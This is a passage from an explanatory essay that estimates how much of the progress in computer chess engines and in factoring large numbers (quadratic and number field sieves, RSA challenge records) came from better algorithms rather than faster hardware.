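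*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts an Elo gain of ΔE in Stockfish into an efficiency gain of exp(ΔE/143), so every 99 points halve the compute needed. The result depends heavily on the choice of rating, since a gain of 379 points gives a factor of 14 and a gain of 631 gives 82. Hippke measured a factor of 32, which lies between them. The formula assumes that every doubling of compute is worth the same number of points, so it can be right only for games in which a doubling is worth 99.

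Updating the comparison runs into the same difficulty. In 2026, the Stockfish project reported gains of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17 and up to 44 for version 19 over version 18, which together could be 90 points. If doubling the compute adds 99 points, the two releases nearly halved the compute needed for the same play. But in the project's sixty-second games with lopsided openings, a doubling added only about 38 points for Stockfish 14, and at that rate a 90-point gain reduces the compute needed by a factor of about five. Only matches at equal strength could show which estimate is right.

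Hippke's factor of 32 may also be too low for longer games. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less and expected the result to hold for longer ones. That is doubtful, because in a later comparison of Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14, the factor rose from 6 to about 16 in longer games. However, Stockfish 13 uses a trained neural network and Stockfish 3 does not, so part of Stockfish 13's advantage came from compute used during development, which these matches don't count.

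### Fifty times or no limit

Christiano compared his preferred old engine, the 1995 version of Fritz, with Stockfish 8. He chose version 8 because it has no neural network, so the comparison leaves out most of the compute used in development. His figures are approximate because he worked from Hippke's graphs, and neither of them had published a summary.

With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 championship while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner did. With the old software on modern hardware, it could have cut that spending by a factor of far more than 1,000. Hardware had therefore contributed much more at the 1995 level of play. Christiano thought software had contributed more at the 2015 level, because the old program could hardly reach that level on any machine.

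Both statements can be true because only the software factor depends on the level of play. Cheaper processors lower the price of a calculation by the same factor whether the engine is weak or strong. The software factor is the extra compute Fritz needs to match Stockfish, and it grows with the level of play because each doubling of compute adds less to Fritz's strength. At the 1995 level, the software factor was 50, well below the gain from hardware. At some higher level the two factors are equal, and above that level the software factor is larger.

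It can even become infinite. Suppose the next doubling of compute is worth 40 Elo to an old engine and each later one is worth 10 percent less than the one before. It then gains 40 points, 36, 32.4 and so on, and the whole series adds up to 400. These are invented numbers, but they show how fast the cost rises:

| Lead of the new engine | Compute the old engine needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 200 Elo | about 100 times as much |
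| 300 Elo | about 9,000 times as much |
| 450 Elo | no amount is enough |

The old engine needs 90 times more compute to overcome a 300-point lead, even though that lead is only 50% larger than a 200-point one.

In practice, the old engine would need days for each move long before it reached a mathematical limit, so an experimenter would have to estimate the factor by extrapolation. The first of Christiano's matches is therefore much easier to run than the second, since it only requires slowing the new engine down.

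### Giving the old engine a thousand times longer

Two other tests used the easier method, though neither found the exact point of equality. In 2014 the chess company ChessBase put Komodo 8, then a leading engine, on a smartphone and played it against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a fast quad-core desktop. ChessBase's *Komodo 8* reports that when Komodo ran on both devices, the phone took about 50 times as long to search the starting position to a depth of 20 plies. Komodo still won four games and drew the other two. Six games are too few to estimate a rating difference, but they suggest that eight years of software progress was worth more than a 50-fold difference in hardware speed.

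Roman Zhukov's test in 2020 was much larger. He posted it in the forum thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, where Raphexon (2020) was testing Stockfish against old chess computers. Zhukov compared Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, with a version of Stockfish from April 2020, a few months before it got a neural network. Both ran on one core of the same processor. Fruit searched 275 million positions per move, taking 157 seconds on average, while Stockfish searched 187,000 in about a tenth of a second.

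Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11. Fruit used about 1,100 times as much processor time in total and was still 151 Elo behind. With only 100 games, the true difference could plausibly be between 100 and 210 Elo, but Stockfish was clearly stronger. The hardware-equivalent gain is therefore more than 1,100, though we can't tell from Zhukov's result how much more.

Zhukov pointed out that 187,000 positions in three minutes is about 1,000 per second. Hippke lists the same speed for Stockfish 8 on a 33 MHz 386 from 1989. Ignoring differences in memory, the match was roughly like Stockfish on that PC playing Fruit on a 2010 processor, both at tournament pace.

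This is close to Christiano's first match, because Fruit ran on a machine only a few years newer than itself. A gap this large is hard to explain as adaptation to bigger computers, since Stockfish had the small one. The gain is also far above the 50 for Fritz, even though fewer years separate the engines. The table compares the rates of software progress that these tests imply.

| Engines compared | Years apart | Extra compute the older engine needs | Years for software to halve the compute |
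|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz (1995) and Stockfish 8 | 21 | about 50 times | 3.7 |
| Fruit 2.1 and Stockfish of April 2020 | 15 | more than 1,100 times | under 1.5 |
| Deep Shredder 10 and Komodo 8 | 8 | probably more than 50 times | under 1.4 |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | 8 | 32 times | 1.6 |
| Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17, short games | 3 | 6 times | 1.2 |
| Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17, longer games | 3 | about 16 times | 0.8 |

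The later tests may show faster progress partly because they used stronger play as their reference level. The last two rows show that changing this level alone can change the rate for the same pair of engines. Software development may also have sped up, since Stockfish is a large open project and Fritz was a commercial program with far fewer people behind it. The six figures are not enough to separate the effects of these two factors.

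Chess software appears to have improved faster than home-computer hardware since about 2005, at the levels of play people now care about. In Hippke's comparison, processors took 2.7 years to double in speed from 2013 to 2021, even with all their cores in use.

In October 2025, chess programmers and enthusiasts, including mclane, syzygy and jefk (2025), argued about Zhukov's result in *The future of computer chess*. The participant syzygy considered it overwhelming evidence of better software. He estimated that a single processor core had become less than ten times faster between 2005 and 2020, and said the Stockfish of 2020 would have run perfectly well on a computer from 2005. Christopher Whittington replied that most of the progress was "hardware enabled", because fast machines with plenty of memory had made new methods possible. He suggested limiting Stockfish's tables to 64 kilobytes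 to see how much of its advantage remained.

That limit is far too strict for a comparison with 2005, since syzygy said his own PC had two gigabytes of memory that year. Zhukov gave Stockfish 8 megabytes for its table of positions and Fruit 256 megabytes, so memory can't explain the result on a machine of that period. Memory could still matter on a real 386.

Whittington's argument is stronger when applied to how programmers found the improvements. Syzygy agreed that hardware had helped there, through the internet and through computers fast enough to test each change in many quick games. The Stockfish that beat Fruit with a tenth of a second per move came from years of such testing, and a programmer in 2005 could not have repeated all of it on the machines of the time.

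## How does the work of factoring grow with the length of the number?

Factoring doesn't have the complications that opponents and draws cause in chess. An answer such as 2041 = 13 × 157 is either right or wrong, and the reference level is the length of the number in decimal digits.

Length is a fair measure of the work only when numbers are equally hard to factor. An even number with 300 digits, for example, has 2 as an obvious factor. Researchers therefore test their methods on hard numbers, typically products of two primes of similar length. The RSA encryption system, introduced in the late 1970s, uses such numbers as public keys, and anyone who can factor a key can read the messages it protects. This gave people a practical reason to study how the work of factoring grows with length.

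### From trial division to equal squares

The simplest method, trial division, divides N by the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until one goes in exactly. For a hard number this takes about √N steps, so two more digits mean ten times the work. In *Smooth Numbers and the Quadratic Sieve*, Pomerance calls this an enormous calculation at 30 digits and an impossible one for numbers only slightly longer. A machine ten times faster can factor numbers two digits longer in the same time, whatever the starting length.

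Faster methods look for pairs of squares. The number 8051 equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Few numbers are so close to a square, but in the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik saw that the difference between two squares, u² − v², need only be a multiple of N. This difference equals (u − v) × (u + v), so if N divides neither bracket on its own, each bracket must share a factor with N. Euclid's algorithm then finds the shared factor almost instantly.

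*A Tale of Two Sieves* (Pomerance, 1996) shows how Kraitchik might have factored 2041. The first square above 2041 is 46², so he subtracts 2041 from 46², 47² and so on, and looks for results whose prime factors are all small.

| x | x² − 2041 | Prime factors | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 75 | 3 × 5² | yes |
| 47 | 168 | 2³ × 3 × 7 | yes |
| 48 | 263 | 263 | no |
| 49 | 360 | 2³ × 3² × 5 | yes |
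| 50 | 459 | 3³ × 17 | no |
| 51 | 560 | 2⁴ × 5 × 7 | yes |

A number is *smooth* if it has no prime factor above a chosen bound, and a row with a smooth value is a *relation*. None of the four smooth values is a square, but their product is 50,400² because every prime occurs in it an even number of times. The product of the matching x² is (46 × 47 × 49 × 51)². Dividing 50,400 by 2041 leaves a remainder of 1,416, and dividing 46 × 47 × 49 × 51 by 2041 leaves 311, so 1,416² and 311² differ by a multiple of 2041. The difference 1,416 − 311 is 1,105, which shares the factor 13 with 2041.

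A program can find such a combination systematically by recording which primes occur an odd number of times in each relation, then using linear algebra to choose relations in which all the odd counts cancel. It is certain to find one once it has more relations than primes. With four primes, that means five relations, so four were enough here only by luck. Some combinations are useless, such as the values at x = 41, 45 and 49, which lead to 601 and 1,440. Because these add up to 2041, they don't give a factor. At least half of the possible pairs of squares do, so when one fails, the program tries another combination.

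### The quadratic sieve

When N is large, almost none of the candidates x² − N are smooth, so testing each one by trial division wastes a lot of time. In 1981 Pomerance realised that a sieve could find the smooth ones. In the example, 7 divides x² − 2041 only when x leaves a remainder of 2 or 5 on division by 7, which happens at 47, 51, 54, 58 and so on. A program can therefore step through the list at regular intervals and divide by 7 only the candidates that are multiples of 7. It does the same for every other prime in use and for prime powers, and the entries reduced to 1 are the smooth ones. This method, the *quadratic sieve*, takes only about three steps per candidate on average if the primes go up to 100 million, whereas trial division could need millions.

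The bound on the primes has to be a compromise. With a low bound, smooth candidates are very rare. With a high one they are common, but the program needs more of them because there are more primes to cancel. Pomerance estimates the chance that a number of size X has no prime factor above X^(1/u) as roughly u^(−u), and the total work as X^(1/u) × u^u. For a 100-digit N, the candidates have about 50 digits, and these estimates give:

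| Bound on the primes | Smooth candidates | Steps in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 47 million | 47 trillion |
| 100 million | 1 in 94,000 | 9 trillion |
| 10 billion | 1 in 3,000 | 31 trillion |

When N is very large, the best bound makes the work about exp(√(2 ln X ln ln X)), which depends only on the size of the candidates. In the quadratic sieve, X is close to √N, so ln X is half of ln N and the 2 disappears:

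quadratic sieve: exp(√(ln N ln ln N))

The continued-fraction method, the leading method around 1980, combined smooth numbers of about the same size as the quadratic sieve's but tested them by trial division. Its running time is exp(√(2 ln N ln ln N)). By these two formulas, the compute needed to factor a 50-digit number with the older method is enough to factor a number of about 89 digits with the quadratic sieve. In practice, Pomerance reports, people could factor numbers twice as long because the sieve needed less compute and had other convenient features.

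### What the number field sieve changes

Smaller candidates are more likely to be smooth. The *number field sieve*, which grew out of an idea that John Pollard circulated in 1988, uses a polynomial to get smaller candidates. One way to find the polynomial is to choose a whole number m and write N in base m. In base 12, 2041 has the digits 1, 2, 2, 1, so f(x) = x³ + 2x² + 2x + 1 equals 2041 at x = 12. This polynomial splits into (x + 1)(x² + x + 1), which at x = 12 gives 13 × 157 and so factors 2041 without any sieving. Polynomials for large numbers almost never split this way.

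When f doesn't split, the program works in a *number field*, a system of numbers that includes a root of f, written α. Any calculation with α can be repeated with m in its place, and the whole-number result is correct up to a multiple of N. The program looks for pairs of small whole numbers a and b for which a − bm and b^d × f(a/b) are both smooth, where d is the degree of f. The second number shows whether a − bα breaks into small pieces in the number field. The program combines enough of these pairs to make one square in the whole numbers and another in the number field. Replacing α with m then gives two ordinary squares that differ by a multiple of N, as before.

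In the quadratic sieve, the candidates have slightly more than half as many digits as N. In the number field sieve, the digits of the two candidates together grow only as roughly the two-thirds power of the digits of N. If N becomes eight times as long, the quadratic sieve's candidates become eight times as long too, but the number field sieve's become only about four times as long. The running time becomes:

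number field sieve: exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The main improvement is that the power of ln N falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The constant 1.923, the cube root of 64/9, applies to general numbers. For numbers close to a high power, such as 2^512 + 1, a special version of the method has a constant of about 1.53. At 150 digits, the smaller constant alone would reduce the work by a factor of about 8,000, so special numbers need a separate list of records.

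### Five stages, one of them expensive

Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) factored RSA-240, a 240-digit number from a public challenge, and reported the computing time for each stage in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*. They measured it in *core-years*. A core-year is one core of a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processor running for a year.

| Stage | What happens | Core-years |
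|---|---|---|
| Polynomial selection | A search for polynomials that make both candidates small and likely to be smooth | 76 |
| Relation collection | Sieving for pairs a, b with two smooth candidates | 794 |
| Filtering | Removal of duplicate and useless relations | negligible |
| Linear algebra | A search for relations that combine into squares | 83 |
| Square root | Calculation of the two square roots and the common factor | negligible |

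Relation collection took 83 percent of the time. It is also the easiest stage to spread over many computers, because each can search its own range without communicating with the others. The search produced 8.9 billion relations, 6 billion of them distinct, and filtering reduced these to a matrix with 282 million rows.

The linear algebra is harder to spread across machines than the sieving. Boudot and colleagues divided each multiplication by the matrix among eight connected machines, which spent about 30 percent of the time exchanging data. Since this stage needs fast connections and a lot of storage, teams usually do extra sieving to make the matrix smaller. A core-year of linear algebra is harder to obtain than a core-year of sieving, but both count equally in the total of 953 core-years.

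### Where the faster method becomes faster

Putting numbers into the two formulas gives this comparison:

| Digits | Quadratic sieve, steps | Number field sieve, steps | Number field sieve is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 6.8 × 10^15 | 3 times slower |
| 150 | 3.3 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 3 times faster |
| 200 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^21 | 30 times faster |
| 250 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^23 | 270 times faster |

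The two are equal at about 124 digits. Beyond that, as numbers get longer, it takes an ever larger hardware speedup to match the gain from the number field sieve. The gain from better pruning in chess also keeps growing.

The formulas ignore how long a step takes, so the real crossover depends on the program and the machine. According to Pomerance, everyone agreed in 1996 that the quadratic sieve was better below 100 digits and the number field sieve above 130, but opinions differed about the numbers in between. The number field sieve was also more sensitive to the amount of memory. The code for the quadratic sieve also kept improving. Kleinjung (2016), in *Quadratic sieving*, proposed a more efficient way to set up its sieving step.

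The number field sieve did better in early tests than the formulas suggest. Dodson and Lenstra (1995), in *NFS with Four Large Primes*, used it to factor a 116-digit number with about 220 mips-years of sieving. (A mips-year is a year's work for a computer that carries out a million instructions per second.) They estimated that the quadratic sieve would have needed about 400. According to the formulas, the number field sieve should be 1.4 times slower than the quadratic sieve at this length, but by their estimate it was 1.8 times faster.

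Much of the difference came from a technique that the formulas leave out. A candidate with one or two prime factors above the bound is not smooth, but the program can still use it if it can match those large primes with the same primes in other candidates. In the quadratic sieve, allowing one large prime makes the work about 2.5 times faster, and allowing a second makes it about 2.5 times faster again for sufficiently long numbers. The number field sieve can handle four large primes, two in each candidate.

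With four large primes, Dodson and Lenstra could not predict when the sieving would be finished. Partway through, 28 million of these incomplete relations had produced only about 41,000 useful combinations. With 18 percent more relations, the number of combinations grew nearly eightfold. Dodson and Lenstra could not fully explain the jump. Improvements like this do not change any exponent in the running time, but they can move the crossover by many digits.

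### What the formulas leave out

In full, both formulas multiply the exponent by 1 + o(1), where o(1) is a correction that shrinks towards zero as N grows. People usually set it to zero, but it can be large for numbers short enough to factor. For a 100-digit number, the estimates in the table of prime bounds put the quadratic sieve's work at about 9 trillion steps with a good bound. The finished formula comes from the same estimates but gives 2,300 trillion, about 250 times as many, because the simplifications used to derive it are accurate only for far longer numbers.

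Le Gluher, Spaenlehauer and Thomé (2020) worked out the correction for the number field sieve as a series of terms in *Refined Analysis of the Asymptotic Complexity of the Number Field Sieve*. The series doesn't help at practical sizes. Compared with the original formula, the estimated work for a 250-digit number is almost 2 billion times higher with the first term included and about 600 times lower with the first two. In their calculations, the series began to converge only for numbers with more than about 31 billion digits. They warn against the common practice of choosing the length of RSA keys by setting the correction to zero and scaling up from a past record.

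Scaling up from a known result works much better when the two numbers are close in length, because most of the formula's error is the same for both. Boudot and colleagues also factored RSA-250, using the same software and similar settings, in roughly 2,700 core-years, 2.8 times the computing time for RSA-240. The number field sieve's formula predicts a ratio of 2.7, while the quadratic sieve's would predict more than 4. For numbers factored with the quadratic sieve, that method's own formula also looks reasonable over a few digits. Denny, Dodson and colleagues, in *On the factorization of RSA-120*, spent about 825 mips-years factoring a 120-digit number with the quadratic sieve. That is about twice Dodson and Lenstra's estimate for 116 digits, and the formula predicts a ratio of 2.2.

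So the formulas are a fair guide to how much more work a slightly longer number will take. The ratios of 3, 30 and 270 are less certain, because they compare two methods whose corrections may differ. The claim that the advantage grows with length is much more certain than any of the three figures.

### How many digits does a faster machine buy?

The same formulas can be turned around to show how many extra digits a tenfold faster machine can factor in the same time.

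| Starting length | Trial division | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 digits | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| 150 digits | 2 | 13 | 18 |
| 200 digits | 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 250 digits | 2 | 17 | 25 |

At 200 digits, the tenfold speedup adds 22 digits with the number field sieve, seven more than with the quadratic sieve. Those 22 digits equal four years of progress at the pace Grace found for factoring records, about 5.5 digits a year. In both sieves, a faster machine adds more digits when the numbers are already longer, whereas in chess each doubling of compute tends to add fewer Elo points than the last. This contrast arises partly because the factoring gains are counted in digits. As a percentage of length, the gain shrinks, from 14 percent at 100 digits (14 digits) to 10 percent at 250 (25 digits).

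The effect is larger over a longer period of hardware progress. Suppose the longest number an old machine can factor with the quadratic sieve in the time allowed has 150 digits, and a new machine is a million times faster.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic sieve | 150 digits | 238 digits |
| Number field sieve | 159 digits | 292 digits |

With the old method, the new machine can factor numbers 88 digits longer than the old machine can. With the new method, the difference is 133 digits. Switching to the new method adds 9 digits on the old machine and 54 on the new one. As with the toy programs A and B, each improvement increases the gain from the other.

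The number field sieve is slower than the quadratic sieve on machines that can only factor short numbers. Around 1980, when 50-digit factorisations were becoming common, it would have run about 20 times slower in a trial at that length, according to the formulas. But Pomerance worked out the form of its running time on a flight in 1989, before anyone had a version that worked for general numbers, and the result persuaded him to take the method seriously. Others thought for some time that it would never be practical.

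He had found the quadratic sieve in the same way, by analysing running times without numerical experiments, and he considers himself lucky that it was competitive. He writes that methods designed on paper usually turn out too awkward to use. Still, the theory gave factoring researchers a reason to develop a method before it was faster on their machines. Chess programmers have no comparable formula for the strength of an engine they can't yet run.

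## How much of the progress in factoring came from algorithms?

The longest number anyone has factored has grown by about 5.5 digits a year since the 1970s. According to Grace, the processor time reported for the records has also grown about 10,000-fold since 1990. Better algorithms and more computation both helped people factor longer numbers, but she left open how much each contributed.

One obstacle was that the challenges set no time limit, so a team with a bigger budget could set a record with an old method by using more computers or running them for longer. Grace would have preferred to know how many digits people could factor in a fixed time. The reports also switched units after 2000, from mips-years to GHz-years (years of a 1 GHz processor). She counted a GHz-year as 1,000 mips-years because that was simple and roughly right, but her curve dips around 2000, which suggests that a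 GHz-year is somewhat more than 1,000 mips-years.

The 10,000-fold increase doesn't measure hardware progress either, because a mips-year is an amount of calculation, which a faster computer finishes sooner. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they became about 700 times faster between 1990 and 2009, when a team factored the 232-digit number RSA-768. The remaining factor of 14 would have to come from more machines or longer runs.

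### The estimate of 40 quadrillion years

*A new kind of cipher* (Gardner, 1977) introduced RSA encryption to readers of *Scientific American*. The column included a message encrypted with a 129-digit key, now called RSA-129, and RSA's inventors offered $100 to whoever could read it. One of them, Ron Rivest, estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years. He assumed the best algorithm then known and an imaginary machine that could multiply two such numbers and take the remainder in a nanosecond.

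Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored the key in April 1994 and reported the solution in a paper named after it, *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. Rivest could not remember how he had reached his estimate, so they tried to reconstruct it. The estimate amounts to 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications. John Pollard's rho method, from the 1970s, would need at most 1.3 × 10^32, a tenth as many, so they suspect that Rivest used it and miscounted the zeros. The corrected estimate would still have been 4 quadrillion years.

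The choice of method mattered far more than the extra zero. The rho method takes about √p steps to find a prime factor p, so its work rises tenfold for every two digits added to the factor. Rivest and his co-inventors soon published a much lower estimate, based on an early sieve by Richard Schroeppel and the formula people later used for the quadratic sieve. For a 125-digit number, that formula gives about 3 × 10^17 steps, or ten years on Rivest's machine if each step takes a nanosecond. Atkins and colleagues warn that such figures have no significant digits, but even with a large error, the estimate would still be far below 40 quadrillion years.

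Atkins and colleagues also calculated how the same imaginary machine would do with the elliptic curve method, which was invented later. It would have a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than Rivest's estimate, and they credit this gain entirely to better methods. The hardware is the same in both cases, but most of the gain had already appeared on paper by 1978. The factor of 240 quadrillion also includes Rivest's probable slip, and it is measured from a method that was already far from the best idea available.

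Like Rivest, the mathematician Richard Guy underestimated future methods. In 1976 he wrote that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored numbers of around 80 digits before the end of the century, unless they had a special form. By 1989 a team had factored a 100-digit number.

### More computers, then a better method

RSA Laboratories (1999) listed how much effort it took to factor numbers in the company's factoring challenge. The table adds RSA-155, which a team factored later that year.

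| Number | Date | Method | Mips-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-100 | April 1991 | Quadratic sieve | 7 |
| RSA-110 | April 1992 | Quadratic sieve | 75 |
| RSA-120 | June 1993 | Quadratic sieve | 830 |
| RSA-129 | April 1994 | Quadratic sieve | 5,000 |
| RSA-130 | April 1996 | Number field sieve | 1,000 |
| RSA-140 | February 1999 | Number field sieve | 2,000 |
| RSA-155 | August 1999 | Number field sieve | 8,400 |

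Factoring RSA-129 took about 700 times as much effort as factoring RSA-100, which is 29 digits shorter. The quadratic sieve's formula predicts only about a 300-fold increase, so there is no sign that improvements to the method were saving work. The extra digits came from more compute. For RSA-129, about 600 volunteers ran the program for some 220 days on more than 1,600 machines, ranging from slow home PCs to Cray supercomputers.

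Over the next five years, the length rose by another 11 digits while the effort fell by 60 percent. More computers can't explain that.

### RSA-129 against RSA-130

RSA-129 and RSA-130 are close enough in length to allow a nearly direct comparison of the two sieves. Mips-years are a poor unit for this because sieving depends on a computer's memory as much as on its processor. For RSA-129, Atkins and colleagues calculated between 1,700 and almost 6,000 mips-years, depending on which computer they used as the basis. They also estimated that the job would have taken about 120 years on one Sparc 10, a workstation of the time. Cowie, Dodson and colleagues reported in *A World Wide Number Field Sieve Factoring Record* that the sieving for RSA-130 would have taken 16.5 years on the same model with 24 megabytes of memory.

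RSA-130 is also the harder number. By the quadratic sieve's formula, it would have taken that method about 25 percent longer than RSA-129, or 150 years. The number field sieve's hardware-equivalent gain at 130 digits was therefore about nine. With less memory, the gain was smaller:

| Memory available for sieving | Years for RSA-130 | Gain over the quadratic sieve |
|---|---|---|
| 12 megabytes | 32 | 4.7 |
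| 16 megabytes | 25 | 6 |
| 24 megabytes | 16.5 | 9 |
| 48 megabytes | 14.5 | 10 |

The last column compares each time with the same 150 years. The program for RSA-129 needed only about 10.5 megabytes of memory. Its developers kept it small because most computers on the Internet in 1994 had less than 16 megabytes, and many had 8. On such machines, the number field sieve would have lost about half of its advantage, or more. So part of that advantage depended on better hardware, much as some improvements to chess engines may help only on large computers.

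The 16.5 years cover only the sieving. The linear algebra was much harder than for RSA-129, with about seven times as many rows and columns in the matrix. It took 67.5 hours on one processor of a Cray C-90 supercomputer. If that processor was 100 times as fast as a Sparc 10, the same work would have taken about nine months on the workstation. Adding that barely changes the ratio, but the matrix also needed 700 megabytes of memory, far more than any volunteer's PC had. According to the lecture slides *The Number Field Sieve*, this stage had seemed daunting in 1992.

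The computing time the volunteers spent on RSA-130 is uncertain because many of their computers had too little memory to work efficiently. The team's announcement, *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996), says that about 500 mips-years would have been enough if every machine had at least 24 megabytes. RSA Laboratories gives a figure twice as high. RSA-130 therefore took between a tenth and a fifth of the computing time needed for RSA-129.

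A ninefold gain is much larger than the factor of about 1.25 that the formulas for the two sieves predict at this length. The details of the program matter a great deal. Cowie and colleagues, for example, had 15 candidate pairs of polynomials, ranked by an expert's measure of quality. They tested all of them with short sieving runs and found that the pair ranked 14th was the best. It produced 73 percent more relations than the worst pair, an improvement that doesn't change any exponent in the formulas.

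### How the gain grew by 155 digits

Many companies in the 1990s used RSA keys of 512 bits, or 155 digits. Atkins and colleagues estimated that factoring one with the quadratic sieve would take at least 500,000 mips-years, and probably closer to a million. Cowie and colleagues thought sieving with the number field sieve could take less than five times the effort of RSA-129, or about 25,000 mips-years. When a team factored RSA-155 in 1999, it needed about 8,400 mips-years.

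The gain at 155 digits was a factor of at least 60, and about 120 if the higher estimate is right. Nobody factored RSA-155 with the quadratic sieve, so these figures rely on extrapolating over 26 digits. The extrapolation is probably too low. When Atkins and colleagues used the same formula to predict the effort for RSA-129 from that for RSA-120, they got 4,200 mips-years, near the bottom of the 4,000 to 6,000 they actually spent.

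According to the formulas, the number field sieve's advantage should roughly triple between 130 and 155 digits, raising the gain from 9 to about 27. The rest of the increase, a factor of two or more, must come from other sources. The most important was probably a better way of choosing polynomials, developed by Brian Murphy and Peter Montgomery and first used for RSA-140. Factoring RSA-155 took about half the time that the formula predicted from RSA-140. Newer workstations also had faster memory, which speeds up sieving but hardly affects a computer's mips rating, so some of this apparent progress in algorithms came from hardware.

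It is harder to say whether the method improved between RSA-130 and RSA-140. By the formula, RSA-140 should take four times the work. If RSA-130 took 1,000 mips-years, the work only doubled, which implies a twofold gain from better algorithms. If it took 500, the work rose fourfold, as predicted, which implies no gain.

By these figures, algorithms supplied roughly 40 percent of the digits gained in the 1990s. With the quadratic sieve, raising the effort from the 5,000 mips-years spent on RSA-129 to the 8,400 spent on RSA-155 would have added about three digits. RSA-155 is 26 digits longer than RSA-129, so algorithms supplied about 23. Over the whole period from RSA-100 to RSA-155, the numbers grew by 55 digits, of which compute supplied about 32 and algorithms the other 23.

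This division credits compute with everything the old method could have done with more compute. If we instead change the method first, keeping to the 7 mips-years spent on RSA-100, the number field sieve of 1999 adds perhaps five digits. Compute then gets credit for the other 50, and algorithms' share falls below 10 percent.

### A test on identical processors

By 2009 every record for general numbers used the number field sieve, so later progress had to come from improvements to that method or from more compute. Boudot and colleagues asked how much of their success in factoring the 240-digit RSA-240 was due to hardware. They thought comparing its 953 core-years with the figure for RSA-768, from ten years earlier, would mean very little, so they used another problem to make a better comparison.

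The *discrete logarithm* problem is to find an exponent x, given a prime p and two numbers g and y, such that g^x leaves the remainder y when divided by p. Some encryption systems depend on its difficulty, and the number field sieve can solve it in stages similar to those for factoring. Alongside factoring RSA-240, the team solved this problem for a prime of the same length. The previous record, from 2016, was for a prime of 768 bits, or 232 digits. The team that set it reported that relation collection took about 4,000 core-years on Intel Xeon E5-2660 processors.

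Boudot and colleagues had identical processors and ran their relation-collection program on them with their own settings. They projected that the whole stage would have taken about 3,100 core-years. By the number field sieve's formula, the new problem was about 2.25 times harder, so the old program would have needed about 9,000 core-years for it, or 2.9 times as many as the new program. If this is right, software halved the compute needed about every two years.

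Most of the team's calculations ran on a newer processor, the Xeon Gold 6130, where the same stage took 2,400 core-years. The results fill three of the four cells of a swap experiment:

| Relation collection for the 240-digit prime | Xeon E5-2660 | Xeon Gold 6130 |
|---|---|---|
| Software of the 2016 record | about 9,000 core-years (extrapolated) | not tested |
| Software of Boudot and colleagues | about 3,100 core-years (projected) | 2,400 core-years |

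Better software cut the core time needed for this stage by a factor of 2.9, while a newer core cut it by a factor of only 1.3. The hardware figure excludes any increase in cores per processor and any fall in price, so it understates the benefit of new hardware to someone buying computers.

### Where the factor of 2.9 came from

The gain came from better settings and ideas that specialists already knew, and did not require a new method. For example, the program divides up its search by choosing a large prime and looking only at candidates divisible by it. Boudot and colleagues instead used products of two smaller primes, which let them search a smaller area for each choice without making the matrix larger. Someone had proposed this for factoring in 2006, but as far as they knew, nobody had used it in a real computation.

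They also sieved only one of the two numbers that have to be smooth. This left so few candidates that the program could check the other number in large batches. It multiplied many primes together and found the factors that the product shared with those numbers. Skipping the second sieve saved about half the time and memory. The team that set the 2016 record also used the batch technique, so it can explain only part of the difference.

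Choosing good settings is difficult because they affect each other, and a choice that speeds up the sieving can produce a matrix that is too large to handle. Boudot and colleagues therefore built a simulator that ran the real sieve on a small sample, then produced fake relations by replacing the primes in the real ones with others of similar size. They filtered the fake relations to estimate the size of the matrix. For the discrete logarithm, an estimate made at the start of relation collection was within 10 percent of the true size. For RSA-240, the team shrank the simulated data 100-fold to save memory and disk space, and the estimate was still within 17 percent.

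There is no sign that the saving in relation collection came from moving work to other stages. The new computation used about 780 core-years outside relation collection on the faster processor, compared with about 1,300 in 2016, and it solved a harder problem.

The main reason not to apply the 2.9 directly to factoring is that different choices work best for the two problems. For discrete logarithms, the linear algebra becomes the bottleneck unless the sieving keeps the matrix small. The products of two primes helped keep it small, but the team did not use them for RSA-240. The team used the batch technique for only part of the RSA-240 search, though this was its first use in a record factorisation of a general number. For the rest, it found that the traditional approach of sieving both numbers worked better. Factoring may therefore have gained less. The 2.9 also comes from a comparison with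 only one earlier computation, whose settings may have been unusually poor or unusually good.

### From RSA-768 to RSA-260

Despite its weaknesses, the comparison with RSA-768 gives a rough upper limit on the gain from better software in factoring itself. Boudot and colleagues say that the 768-bit discrete logarithm took 3.5 times as many core-years as RSA-768, which puts RSA-768 at about 1,500 core-years. The formula scales that to about 3,400 for a number the length of RSA-240. The actual figure was 953, so ten years of better software and faster cores together reduced the core-years needed by a factor of 3.6.

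The cores became at least 1.3 times faster over that decade, because the ones used for RSA-768 were slower than the E5-2660. That leaves a factor of at most 2.8 for software, so software took at least six or seven years to halve the compute needed for factoring. This is much slower than the rate for discrete logarithms, though the later discrete-logarithm record was compared with a much more recent earlier record.

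It is harder to separate the contributions of algorithms and hardware in the decade before RSA-768. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* described the effort in terms of a 2.2 GHz machine. With Grace's conversion, 1,500 years on such a machine is about 3.3 million mips-years, or about 400 times the effort for RSA-155. The formula predicts about 6,000 times as much work, which would leave a factor of 15 for better algorithms. But the formula is unreliable across a gap of 77 digits, and if a GHz-year equals more than 1,000 mips-years, the true factor is smaller.

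The records have also slowed down. The longest factored number grew by 77 digits between 1999 and 2009, but by only 18 over the next decade, reaching 250 digits with RSA-250 in 2020. RSA-250 has 829 bits, fewer than once expected. When RSA-768 was factored in 2009, it seemed reasonable to expect an academic team to factor a 1,024-bit key within ten years, although that would be about a thousand times harder.

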